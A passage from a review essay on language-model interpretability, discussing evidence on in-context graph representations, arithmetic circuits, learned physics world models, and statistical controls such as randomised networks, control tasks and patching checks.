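Two replies argue that the pattern is more than a by-product. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed a three-dimensional part of the activations that contained most of the pattern. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing a random part of the same size had no effect. With 32 previous-token heads ablated, accuracy was 28 per cent, and removing the pattern as well reduced it to 20 per cent, close to the 18.8 per cent expected by chance. But the pattern consists of differences between the activations for the 16 words, so removing it may also make the current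 word harder to identify, which would impair an induction circuit too.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, used two graphs, the grid and a ring of 16 words. They took the model's late activations from a walk on the grid and inserted them into a walk on the ring that ended on the same word. The model then favoured that word's neighbours on the grid, including words that had never been its neighbours in the ring prompt. They took this as evidence that copying alone does not explain the model's predictions. However, the model could have seen those pairs of words in the grid prompt, where an induction circuit could have used them to produce the predictions that the researchers then transferred.

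Kowalyshyn and colleagues' steering experiment is more convincing. They calculated the average difference between activations on the two graphs and added it to the activations on new ring prompts. This moved the predictions 45 per cent of the way from the ring to the grid, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to carry some general signal about which graph it is on. Adding this signal did much less to make the model predict specific neighbours that were absent from the ring prompt. They conclude that copying and a representation of the graph work together.

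Even if the model represents the graph, it may not be able to make much use of that representation. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori et al., 2026) reproduced the geometric patterns but found that models often couldn't use them flexibly for other tasks.

A one-way walk would better test whether the model relies on a map. The prompt could include many steps from "apple" to "bird" but none back, while allowing steps in both directions between other neighbours. A map of neighbours gives a reason to predict "apple" after "bird", but simple induction does not. If the model made that prediction, the induction circuit could not be the whole explanation.

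## Predicting new cases: circuits, probes and collections of rules

A one-way walk would test the copying and map accounts on a step that neither was built to fit. New cases are also useful in the wider dispute, because a regression or a circuit can match the data it was built from and still fail on other data. Arithmetic is convenient for such tests because a problem can be rewritten in words without changing its answer.

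### From digits to words

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked whether the neurons a model uses for "44 + 22 =" predict its success on "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". They tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems with two or three numbers. Each problem was written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

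To find the neurons, they paired each problem $x$ with a version $x'$ in which plus and minus change places, such as "44 − 22 =". If the model answers $\hat y$ to the first and $\hat y'$ to the second, its preference on reading an input $z$ is

$$m(z) = \log P(\hat y \mid z) - \log P(\hat y' \mid z).$$

They rescaled this preference to a quantity $M$ that is 1 on the original problem and 0 on the flipped one. Each MLP neuron $i$, read at the last position of the prompt, then gets the score

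$$s_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{x'},$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation. The score is a quick estimate of how far $M$ would move if researchers patched that neuron alone. The digit circuit is the 1 per cent of neurons with the highest average scores on problems in digits.

Both answers in the formula are the ones the model gave, right or wrong. In Italian, where the models usually fail, a search based on right answers would look for neurons that could have produced those answers instead of the neurons the model used.

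De Varda and colleagues then measured overlap and loading. Overlap is the fraction of all neurons in the digit circuit or a language's circuit that belong to both. Loading is the sum of the digit-circuit neurons' scores on a single problem. It estimates how much of the model's preference would return if researchers patched the whole digit circuit at once.

| | Digits | English | Spanish | Italian |
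|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 87.4% | 36.4% | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Average overlap with the digit circuit | – | 14.5% | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Correlation of overlap with accuracy, across models | – | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.47 (not significant) |
| Models in which loading predicts success on single problems | – | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Median correlation in those models | – | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

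An overlap of 14.5 per cent means that roughly a quarter of the digit circuit also belongs to the English one. Two random sets that each contain 1 per cent of the neurons would overlap by only about 0.5 per cent.

The correlation of 0.75 is less certain because it comes from only 13 models. Even if we treat them as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.92. Several models belong to the same family, so they aren't fully independent. Some other factor might also give better models both more overlap and higher accuracy.

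The results for single problems avoid this difficulty because they compare problems within one model. When loading was low, the model almost always got the word problem wrong. When it was high, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed. So low loading predicts failure better than high loading predicts success, as we would expect if solving a word problem requires both the digit circuit and other steps, such as reading the number words correctly.

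In Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues also built a version of the digit circuit from 400 problems that the model had got wrong. Loading on this version correlated at −0.05 with success in English, compared with 0.38 for a version built from 1,600 problems it had got right. The smaller sample may explain part of the difference. When the researchers balanced the samples so that the model was right on 80 per cent of the problems in every format, the circuit found in each format predicted success in every other format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. A peculiarity of digits could not produce this result, so it is better evidence for a shared arithmetic circuit than the digit results alone.

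### Against probes and confidence

For Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared loading with four other predictors. Two were probes that they trained on 2,000 separate digit problems to predict from the model's activations whether it would answer correctly. The other two measured the model's confidence. One was the average log-probability of the model's own answer. The other was the entropy of its next-token probabilities just before it answers, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.

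The probes worked well on digits, where they ranked a solved problem above a failed one at least 92 per cent of the time. De Varda and colleagues then put all five predictors into one regression for each language and divided the explained variance among them.

| Share of variance in success | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading on the digit circuit | 11.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Answer entropy | 11.9% | 20.4% | 11.1% |

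Loading matched or beat both probes in all three languages, and it still added information when the regression included all the other predictors. But entropy was about as good as loading in English and clearly better in Spanish and Italian. Someone who only wants to know which answers to distrust can therefore do at least as well with entropy, without looking inside the model.

The win over the probes is also less general than it sounds, because both probes were trained on digits and had to transfer to words. A probe trained on labelled Spanish problems might have done better on Spanish, but it would have required those labels, while the circuit requires none. Loading also requires a second run on the flipped problem and a gradient calculation for every case. Loading, the probes and entropy can all make predictions only after the model has run on the problem.

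### A circuit used as a correlate

De Varda and colleagues correlated both loading and entropy with success. The digit circuit came from a method that approximates an intervention, but this use of it is correlational. A third factor, such as how well the model understands Spanish number words, could raise both loading and accuracy.

They checked the approximation by patching. While a model read the flipped problem, they overwrote the digit-circuit neurons with their values from the original problem and measured how much of the original preference returned. More of the preference returned on problems the model answered correctly. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and much larger than the correlation for the same number of random neurons from the same layers.

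The check shows that these neurons affect the answer, and more so on problems the model solves. It doesn't show that their activity makes the answer right, because the patch restores the model's preference for its original answer, right or wrong. A more direct test would be to take a Spanish problem that the model fails, insert the digit circuit's activations from the same problem written in digits, and check whether the model then gives the right answer.

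The comparison with random neurons also does not show how specific the circuit is to arithmetic. Some of its neurons may serve many tasks, as Li and Subramani found for larger components. If loading on a circuit for another task, such as completing lists, predicted success on Spanish sums equally well, the explanation would have little to do with addition. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they measured which neurons two formats share, not what those neurons compute.

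### Does a stable circuit mean a general skill?

An earlier predictor of this kind, proposed in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025), compares circuits within a task. A model that applies one procedure to every addition should have similar circuits for short and long numbers. If it learned a separate procedure for each length, it would eventually be given numbers of a length for which it had no procedure.

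Sun gives each connection $e$ a number $c(e)$, the average change in performance from ablating it. Two versions of a task are similar if they rank the connections in nearly the same order, as measured by Spearman's rank correlation. Sun therefore doesn't need an arbitrary cut-off to decide which connections belong to a circuit, which makes many circuit comparisons unstable.

Sun compared 64 versions of addition in Gemma 2 2B, one for each combination of lengths when both numbers have one to eight digits. The versions fell into about five families at a rank correlation threshold of 0.6. Additions with a longer first number belonged to a different family from those with a longer second number. Addition gives the same result in either order, so a model with a general rule should treat both alike. Gemma's accuracy was sometimes more than 20 percentage points higher when the longer number came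 first.

The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there was only one family, which suggests that all the versions rely on some of the same components. Most of the separate families appeared between 0.58 and 0.79. The asymmetry between the first and second number is more persuasive than the count of five families, because it appeared in both the circuits and the accuracy.

A second case shows how much the predictor depends on the researcher's knowledge of the task. Sun gave Phi-1.5, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, logical expressions with and without brackets. In expressions that contain only "not", brackets don't change the answer, yet the model used different circuits and its accuracy fell by 40 per cent when Sun added them. In expressions that also contain "and", where brackets can change the answer, the model also used different circuits, but its accuracy held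 steady. Sun concludes that more stability isn't always better, and that we have to know which inputs ought to share a procedure.

Sun also found that when two larger models reasoned step by step about whether statements on sport were plausible, their circuits became more stable and the models became more accurate. But the questions were grouped at random, so, as Sun points out, the measure reflects how much the circuit varies from sample to sample. None of these experiments compared stability with a simpler predictor, such as the number of digits, on held-out problems. They show that circuits and accuracy vary together, which is a reason to make that comparison.

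### A bag of heuristics

Stable or shared neurons could still carry out a long list of small rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models do arithmetic this way. They studied all four basic operations in Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters).

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those blocks, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for good performance. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem and found patterns that people can describe. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that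 range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. Each active neuron adds a little to the logit for 158, and together they make it the most likely answer.

A program matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. That alone would be weak evidence, because the researchers wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons, and a match required an overlap of only 60 per cent between the problems that activated a neuron and those the rule covers. The researchers also ran an ablation test, which could have shown the account to be wrong. When they set the neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy on problems to which the rule applies fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell less.

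They also used the rules to choose neurons for each problem separately. Ablating neurons whose rules fit the problem did much more damage than ablating the same number whose rules didn't. So the content of the rules predicted which neurons mattered more for each problem, and a probe for the answer would not have predicted this.

The account explained the model's mistakes less well. If the model fails when too few rules apply, the problems it gets wrong should activate fewer of these neurons, but on average more rules applied to those problems than to the ones it got right. The neurons did give slightly less total support to the right answer on the problems it got wrong. So the model seems to have rules for these problems that fire unreliably or give the right answer too little support, though the difference was small and the test used only 100 problems.

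In Pythia, these rules already accounted for most of the model's accuracy at training step 23,000 of 143,000, the first checkpoint that did arithmetic well, so they didn't replace an earlier method. Ablating 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every checkpoint the team examined.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, nearly the same models, and described a single method. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a model stores a number $a$ as

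$$h_a \approx C\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^{\top},$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where the matrix $C$ comes from a regression. The first term places the numbers along a line and the others wrap them round circles, so a single period would give an ordinary helix.

To add 36 and 59, the model would use the clock method proposed for modular addition in small networks, but with several circles of different periods. On the circle of period 10, 6 and 9 give 15, which is the same point as 5, so the last digit is 5. On the circle of period 100, the result is at 95, but neighbouring answers are so close together that a little noise could turn it into 94 or 96. The circles with smaller periods resolve this ambiguity, and the linear term distinguishes 95 from 195.

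The formula is fitted to the activations, but Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested it causally. They changed the first number in a problem and ran GPT-J on the changed problem, replacing the new number's activation with the helix's value for the original number. They then measured how much the logit for the original answer rose.

| Inserted value | Rise in the logit, at the best layer |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
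| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Best general-purpose summary with as many dimensions | 6.13 |
| Polynomial of the same size | 3.09 |

The helix preserved 86 per cent of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. But the general-purpose summary did better than the helix on integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, which suggests that the helix leaves out something those tasks need.

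At the last position, where GPT-J has to produce the sum, a helix for $a+b$ fitted the activations well. Blocks 14 to 18 appear to build this helix from the helices for the two numbers, and blocks 19 to 27 use it to write the answer. Replacing the most important neurons' inputs with fitted waves kept about three-quarters of the performance that the real inputs gave.

The middle step is the weak point because Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find how the blocks combine two helices into one. They suspect the blocks use identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$, but did not isolate that calculation, and a different method could produce the same helix. They also say the clock may be one of several methods in use, particularly in Llama, where the helix for the sum had less effect.

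### Do the accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave of period 10 that peaks when the sum ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that the neuron reads the helix, while Nikankin and colleagues would say that it follows the rule "the result leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 10". Both would be right, and under either description, ablating the neuron would reduce accuracy most on sums ending in 5.

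The rule about results from 150 to 180 is harder to translate. A wave of period 100 that peaks at 165 also peaks at 65 and 265, so a neuron that responds only to one range must combine that wave with the straight-line term or with other waves. The studies also differ in range. One tested Llama on sums up to 1,000, while the other stopped at 198, which is less than two periods of such a wave.

The clock and bag-of-heuristics accounts conflict over how the model adds two numbers. If the clock account is right, one operation works for every pair, whereas if the model has only a bag of heuristics, different rules cover different pairs, and some rules could be missing or wrong. One test is to shift the helix for 36 forward at its own position by one step, then by two, and so on, and to repeat this with many different second numbers. With a clock, the answer should increase by one at each step,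 while with a collection of rules, it might do so for some pairs but jump or stay the same for others.

Anthropic's attribution graphs (2025) suggest something between one shared circuit and a collection of rules. An attribution graph maps how learned features influence one another on a single prompt. It is built from a substitute network that imitates the original with more interpretable units. For 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path in the graph estimated the sum and another computed its last digit. The second path included a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Anthropic's researchers tested graphs like this by suppressing groups of features in the original model and checking the effect on later features and on the output.

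The feature for 6 and 9 looks like an entry in a table, which fits the heuristic account. But it was also active in text without any mention of addition, such as a citation where the year follows from a journal's volume number. Regressions fitted separately to sums, citations and tables of dates would give no reason to expect this reuse. A model can use the same rule in many kinds of text even if no single rule covers all of addition.

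None of these results justifies a general claim about arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found that, for each operation, about 45 per cent of the important neurons were unique to that operation. Most of the models also treat a number such as 226 as one token. A model that splits it into three digits must line up the digits and carry between them, so it may need a different method.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

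The addition case leaves some doubt about whether the model has one rule. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied planetary motion, where the single rule is known, and tested whether a model that predicts well has learned it. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It read the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

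The German astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, from the shapes they trace. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explains those shapes and applies to other problems too:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model which had learned Newton's account should find it easy to learn anything that depends on the same quantities.

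The inductive bias probe tests how a model learns rather than what its activations contain. The researcher creates many small data sets whose answers depend only on the true state of the system, here the masses and the relative positions and velocities, then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on each and checks its answers on other inputs. If the model organises its inputs by state, it should give similar answers for inputs in similar states, whatever the data set. The orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

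In the board game Othello, two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The test labels each board 0 or 1 at random and fine-tunes a model on some of the labels. The model should then give both sequences the same label. A transformer trained to predict legal moves scored 0.70 on this measure, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.71. Vafa and colleagues had another model reconstruct the board. Its boards were often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves, so it had learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict those moves.

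For orbits, they also fine-tuned the model to give the force on each planet. With 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system as training data, its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was

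$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

which doesn't include the distance at all, and neither did two of the others. A comparison model that received the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. Its poor force predictions are evidence that it doesn't readily use Newton's law. The five formulas are weaker evidence that it has five rules, because a search for short formulas can give very different results when it summarises a single function with complicated errors.

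### Replies from 2026

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argued that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the trained model unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 kinds of system outside the training range, the probe's estimates of the force correlated at 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned model.

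They also found signs that fine-tuning had damaged the model. The neurons that changed most carried less information about speed and distance than before, but roughly as much about mass. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, so this training did little to preserve a relationship that held for all stars.

Success after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model already had the knowledge either. For a simulated supernova that no model had learned to predict, the frozen probe's energy estimates were off by about 140 per cent. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18 per cent, evidently because the model learned the answer during the test.

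Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accepted the failure and looked for its cause. Vafa's model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it had to learn from data which bins are neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and the best linear fit from the vectors to the true coordinates had an $R^2$ of 0.86. Without accurate positions, a model can't accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

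Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They used a simpler set of orbits around a fixed sun and varied how many past positions the model could see.

| Past positions available | Force, linear probe | Shape of the ellipse, linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $R^2$ about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
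| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A model given a long history of positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler did. A model given only two positions can't do this reliably, and the force can be read almost perfectly from its internal state. The long-history model also made better predictions, so comparing the two on future positions would favour the one Liu and colleagues call a curve-fitter over the one with Newton's forces.

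Both replies rely on probes, and force is an especially easy quantity for a probe to find in a good predictor. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, a planet's acceleration is approximately

$$\frac{r_{t+1} - 2r_t + r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2},$$

where $r_t$ is its position at step $t$. For a planet of known mass, acceleration gives the force. Any network that holds the last two positions and an accurate guess at the next one therefore contains the force in a form that a linear probe can read, even if it found the next position by continuing an ellipse. To show that the model uses the force, researchers would have to change the represented force and check that the planet turns as Newton's law predicts.

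The replies also test something different from what Vafa and colleagues tested. They use frozen probes, which test whether the information is present in the model. Vafa and colleagues used fine-tuning to test whether the model builds on that information when it learns something new, and found that it did not. Someone who hopes to use such a model for new physics problems needs a model that can build on what it has learned.

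Adding physics to the training can improve a model's forecasts. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a similar orbit model to estimate each planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. Its forecasts improved, even though it did not use those estimates when generating orbits. Across their experiments, however, a more accurate readout of a physical quantity did not always come with better long-range forecasts.

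## Controls that expose a false explanation

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. A scanner divides a brain into thousands of small cubes, and the analysis did not correct for testing so many. If researchers test 10,000 cubes at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 500 will pass by chance.

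*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that findings about neural networks can arise in a similar way. The paper calls a system a dead salmon if we know it has no relevant mechanism but a method still produces an explanation for it. Researchers can easily make one by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers and repeating the analysis. In a randomised copy of BERT, an early Google language model, some activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations. Effects that are too large to be chance but also appear in a random network are harder to deal with.

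### Explanations as estimates

The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions $q$ the explanation has to answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they measure an error $D$. An explanation $e$ is then as good as its average error is small:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{actual result for } q,\ \text{result that } e \text{ predicts})\big].$$

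For a circuit, the questions could be what the network outputs under various ablations. Researchers can try only a sample of questions on a sample of inputs, so they should report how much the circuit changes with new prompts or settings. They should also name an alternative that would undermine the finding, such as "a network with random weights gives the same result". To test it, they apply the method to $B$ networks for which the alternative is true and calculate

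$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of those networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

Twenty such networks can be enough, since $1/21$ is just under 0.05. The paper applied this test to three probes, using 100 randomised networks for each.

| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer is better | No layer is significantly better |
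| Parts of speech (BERT) | Better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places (Pythia 160M) | Better | The last layers are significantly better |

A probe can predict sentiment from a random network because the network still gives each word its own vector. Averaging the vectors over a review keeps some information about which words the review contains, so the probe can learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made that advantage significant.

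For the places, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained word vectors. Those vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. This control therefore measures what the layers add. It would miss anything training had already put into the word vectors, which a comparison with a fully random network would reveal.

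Other controls include shuffled labels, partly trained checkpoints and a random rotation of one layer's activations. Researchers could also use controls to test for a shared circuit. If a search finds as much overlap between two tasks' circuits in a randomised network as in the trained one, the overlap probably comes from the architecture, the prompts or the search method.

### Probes that learn random labels

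A probe can also succeed because it is powerful enough to learn the task by itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech from a model's activations. For the control, the researcher assigns each distinct word a fixed random label, so that "dog" is always 3, "run" is always 1 and "the" is always 3, then trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels.

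The model can't have learned labels that the researcher has just made up, so a probe that predicts them well has memorised which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on this control task selectivity. In an invented example, a large probe gets 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels, while a small one gets 94 and 60. The small probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 34 points instead of 5, so its accuracy is better evidence of what the activations encode.

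A selective probe may still detect information that the model never uses. It may also detect information that was already in the word vectors, so a control task doesn't replace a comparison with a random network.

### Sparse autoencoders without learned features

Many researchers now build circuits from sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a layer's activations. To check that a feature means something, they usually have a language model describe what activates it, then test whether the description predicts where else the feature is active.

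In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. In the largest model, descriptions of features from the randomised copies scored about as well as those from the trained model, though the gap was wider in the smaller models. Scores fell almost to chance only when they gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. A consistent vector for each word therefore seems to be enough to produce features that are easy to describe.

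One measure did separate the trained model from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy $-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$, where $p_t$ is the share of the activity on token $t$. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight words has three bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained model but stayed low in the randomised ones. The trained model's later features therefore seem more abstract, a difference that the average description score does not capture. High entropy alone does not establish abstraction, though, because the version with inconsistent word vectors had it too.

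In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They trained these versions on Gemma 2 2B.

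| Test | Fully trained | Near a random start | Fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

The middle version is less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to where it began. Keeping the directions entirely fixed lowered the scores for reconstruction and for changing facts, so those two scores depend to some extent on learned directions. It did not lower the score for detecting a concept with one feature. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by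 luck, just as some cubes in the salmon's scan appeared active by chance.

They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 67 per cent of the variation but found almost none of the features; one of them found three. The fourth found 99.9 per cent of the features. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, the first three found 7 to 9 per cent and the fourth 43 per cent, mostly the common ones. A circuit built from the features an autoencoder finds could easily leave out a mechanism that the network uses only on unusual inputs.

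### Features against plain probes

If autoencoder features were the concepts a model works with, we might expect a classifier to learn more easily from them than from raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the features that differed most between the two answers and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared the results with those of five standard methods fitted to the raw activations.

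With so many methods, it would be easy to pick a winner in hindsight, so the study simulated a practitioner who chooses the best method on validation data. It then tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved results on separate test data. With plenty of training data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding the probes didn't improve average performance when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced either. Autoencoder probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, such as when they were in another language.

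The last problem arose partly because some features were irrelevant. A probe for the phrase "living room" used a feature for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Removing the less relevant features improved performance on the changed prompts in this task and one other.

These results count against using predictive success as evidence that the model itself uses the autoencoder's features, but they are weaker evidence that the features are wrong. A regression on raw activations can draw on every dimension, so it could predict better even if the model computed with exactly the features the autoencoder found. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested concepts that people had chosen, which the model may not use.

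### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Interventions can also mislead, especially when researchers train them to succeed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that has three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units are $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The signal travels through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ is disconnected because the output ignores it, and $h_2$ is dormant because it is always zero, although changing it would change the output.

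Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The two runs differ along this direction only because of $h_1$. The patch spreads that difference over both units, which changes the activations from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is now $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had replaced the input, even though $h_3$, which normally carries the input, hasn't changed.

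An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in such a block, and one in the residual stream, to carry the position of the names in the gift sentences. They measured how far each patch reduced the margin by which the model scored the right name above the wrong one. A reduction above 100 per cent means the model scores the wrong name higher on average.

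| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and replacing the whole block slightly helps the model, so the block probably doesn't carry the position when the model runs normally. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks.

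Wu and colleagues replied that the first check also rejects good explanations. In the small network, $h_3$ is the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct. But if we remove the part of it that the output weights ignore, patching 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8. The effect falls by 80 per cent, so $h_3$ would count as an illusion under this check. Wu and colleagues also argued that the result for the MLP block was too weak to need explaining, since the patch changed only about 4 per cent of answers. A patch can halve the model's margin without changing its answer, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that three components, each with an effect of nearly 50 per cent, would together change the answer.

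Wu and colleagues also dispute the word "illusion", because they see dormant pathways as real facts about the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the small network are arbitrary, since rotating the axes gives the mixed direction the role of $h_3$. They think GPT-2 is different because such a rotation would have to combine separate components.

### Comparing a part with the whole

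Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing any learned patch with one that involves no learning, which replaces the whole state at the same place. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' activations and $w$ the sensitivity of the output to each activation. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta),$$

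and the effects of any full set of perpendicular directions add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of the whole state. In the small network, $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$ and $w = (0, 2, 1)$.

| Direction patched | Change in output |
|---|---|
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | +4 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ in opposite directions | −4 |
| $h_3$ | +4 |
| Everything | +4 |

Replacing part of the state can have a larger effect than replacing all of it only if the rest pushes the output the other way. The best direction in this network changes the output by about 8.3, twice as much as replacing the whole state. Distributed alignment search usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to find such directions. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, its score was typically two to three times that of replacing the whole state. In their own experiments, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by changing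 only the training objective, to target the effect of the whole state instead of the largest effect.

The same study also mapped six small models and found 4,630 places where replacing the whole state had no clear effect. Distributed alignment search showed an effect at 4,300 of them. A researcher testing for a shared circuit could therefore train one direction to carry a variable in two tasks and succeed at a place that neither task normally uses. Replacing the whole state there in each task would reveal the problem.

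Random networks and control tasks don't compare the effect of a direction with the effect of the whole state at a particular place in the network. But this comparison considers only the size of an effect. The mixed direction in the small network would pass, because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state. Makelov and colleagues had good reasons to accept the direction in GPT-2's residual stream, yet it would fail because its effect is larger than that of the whole state.

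### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

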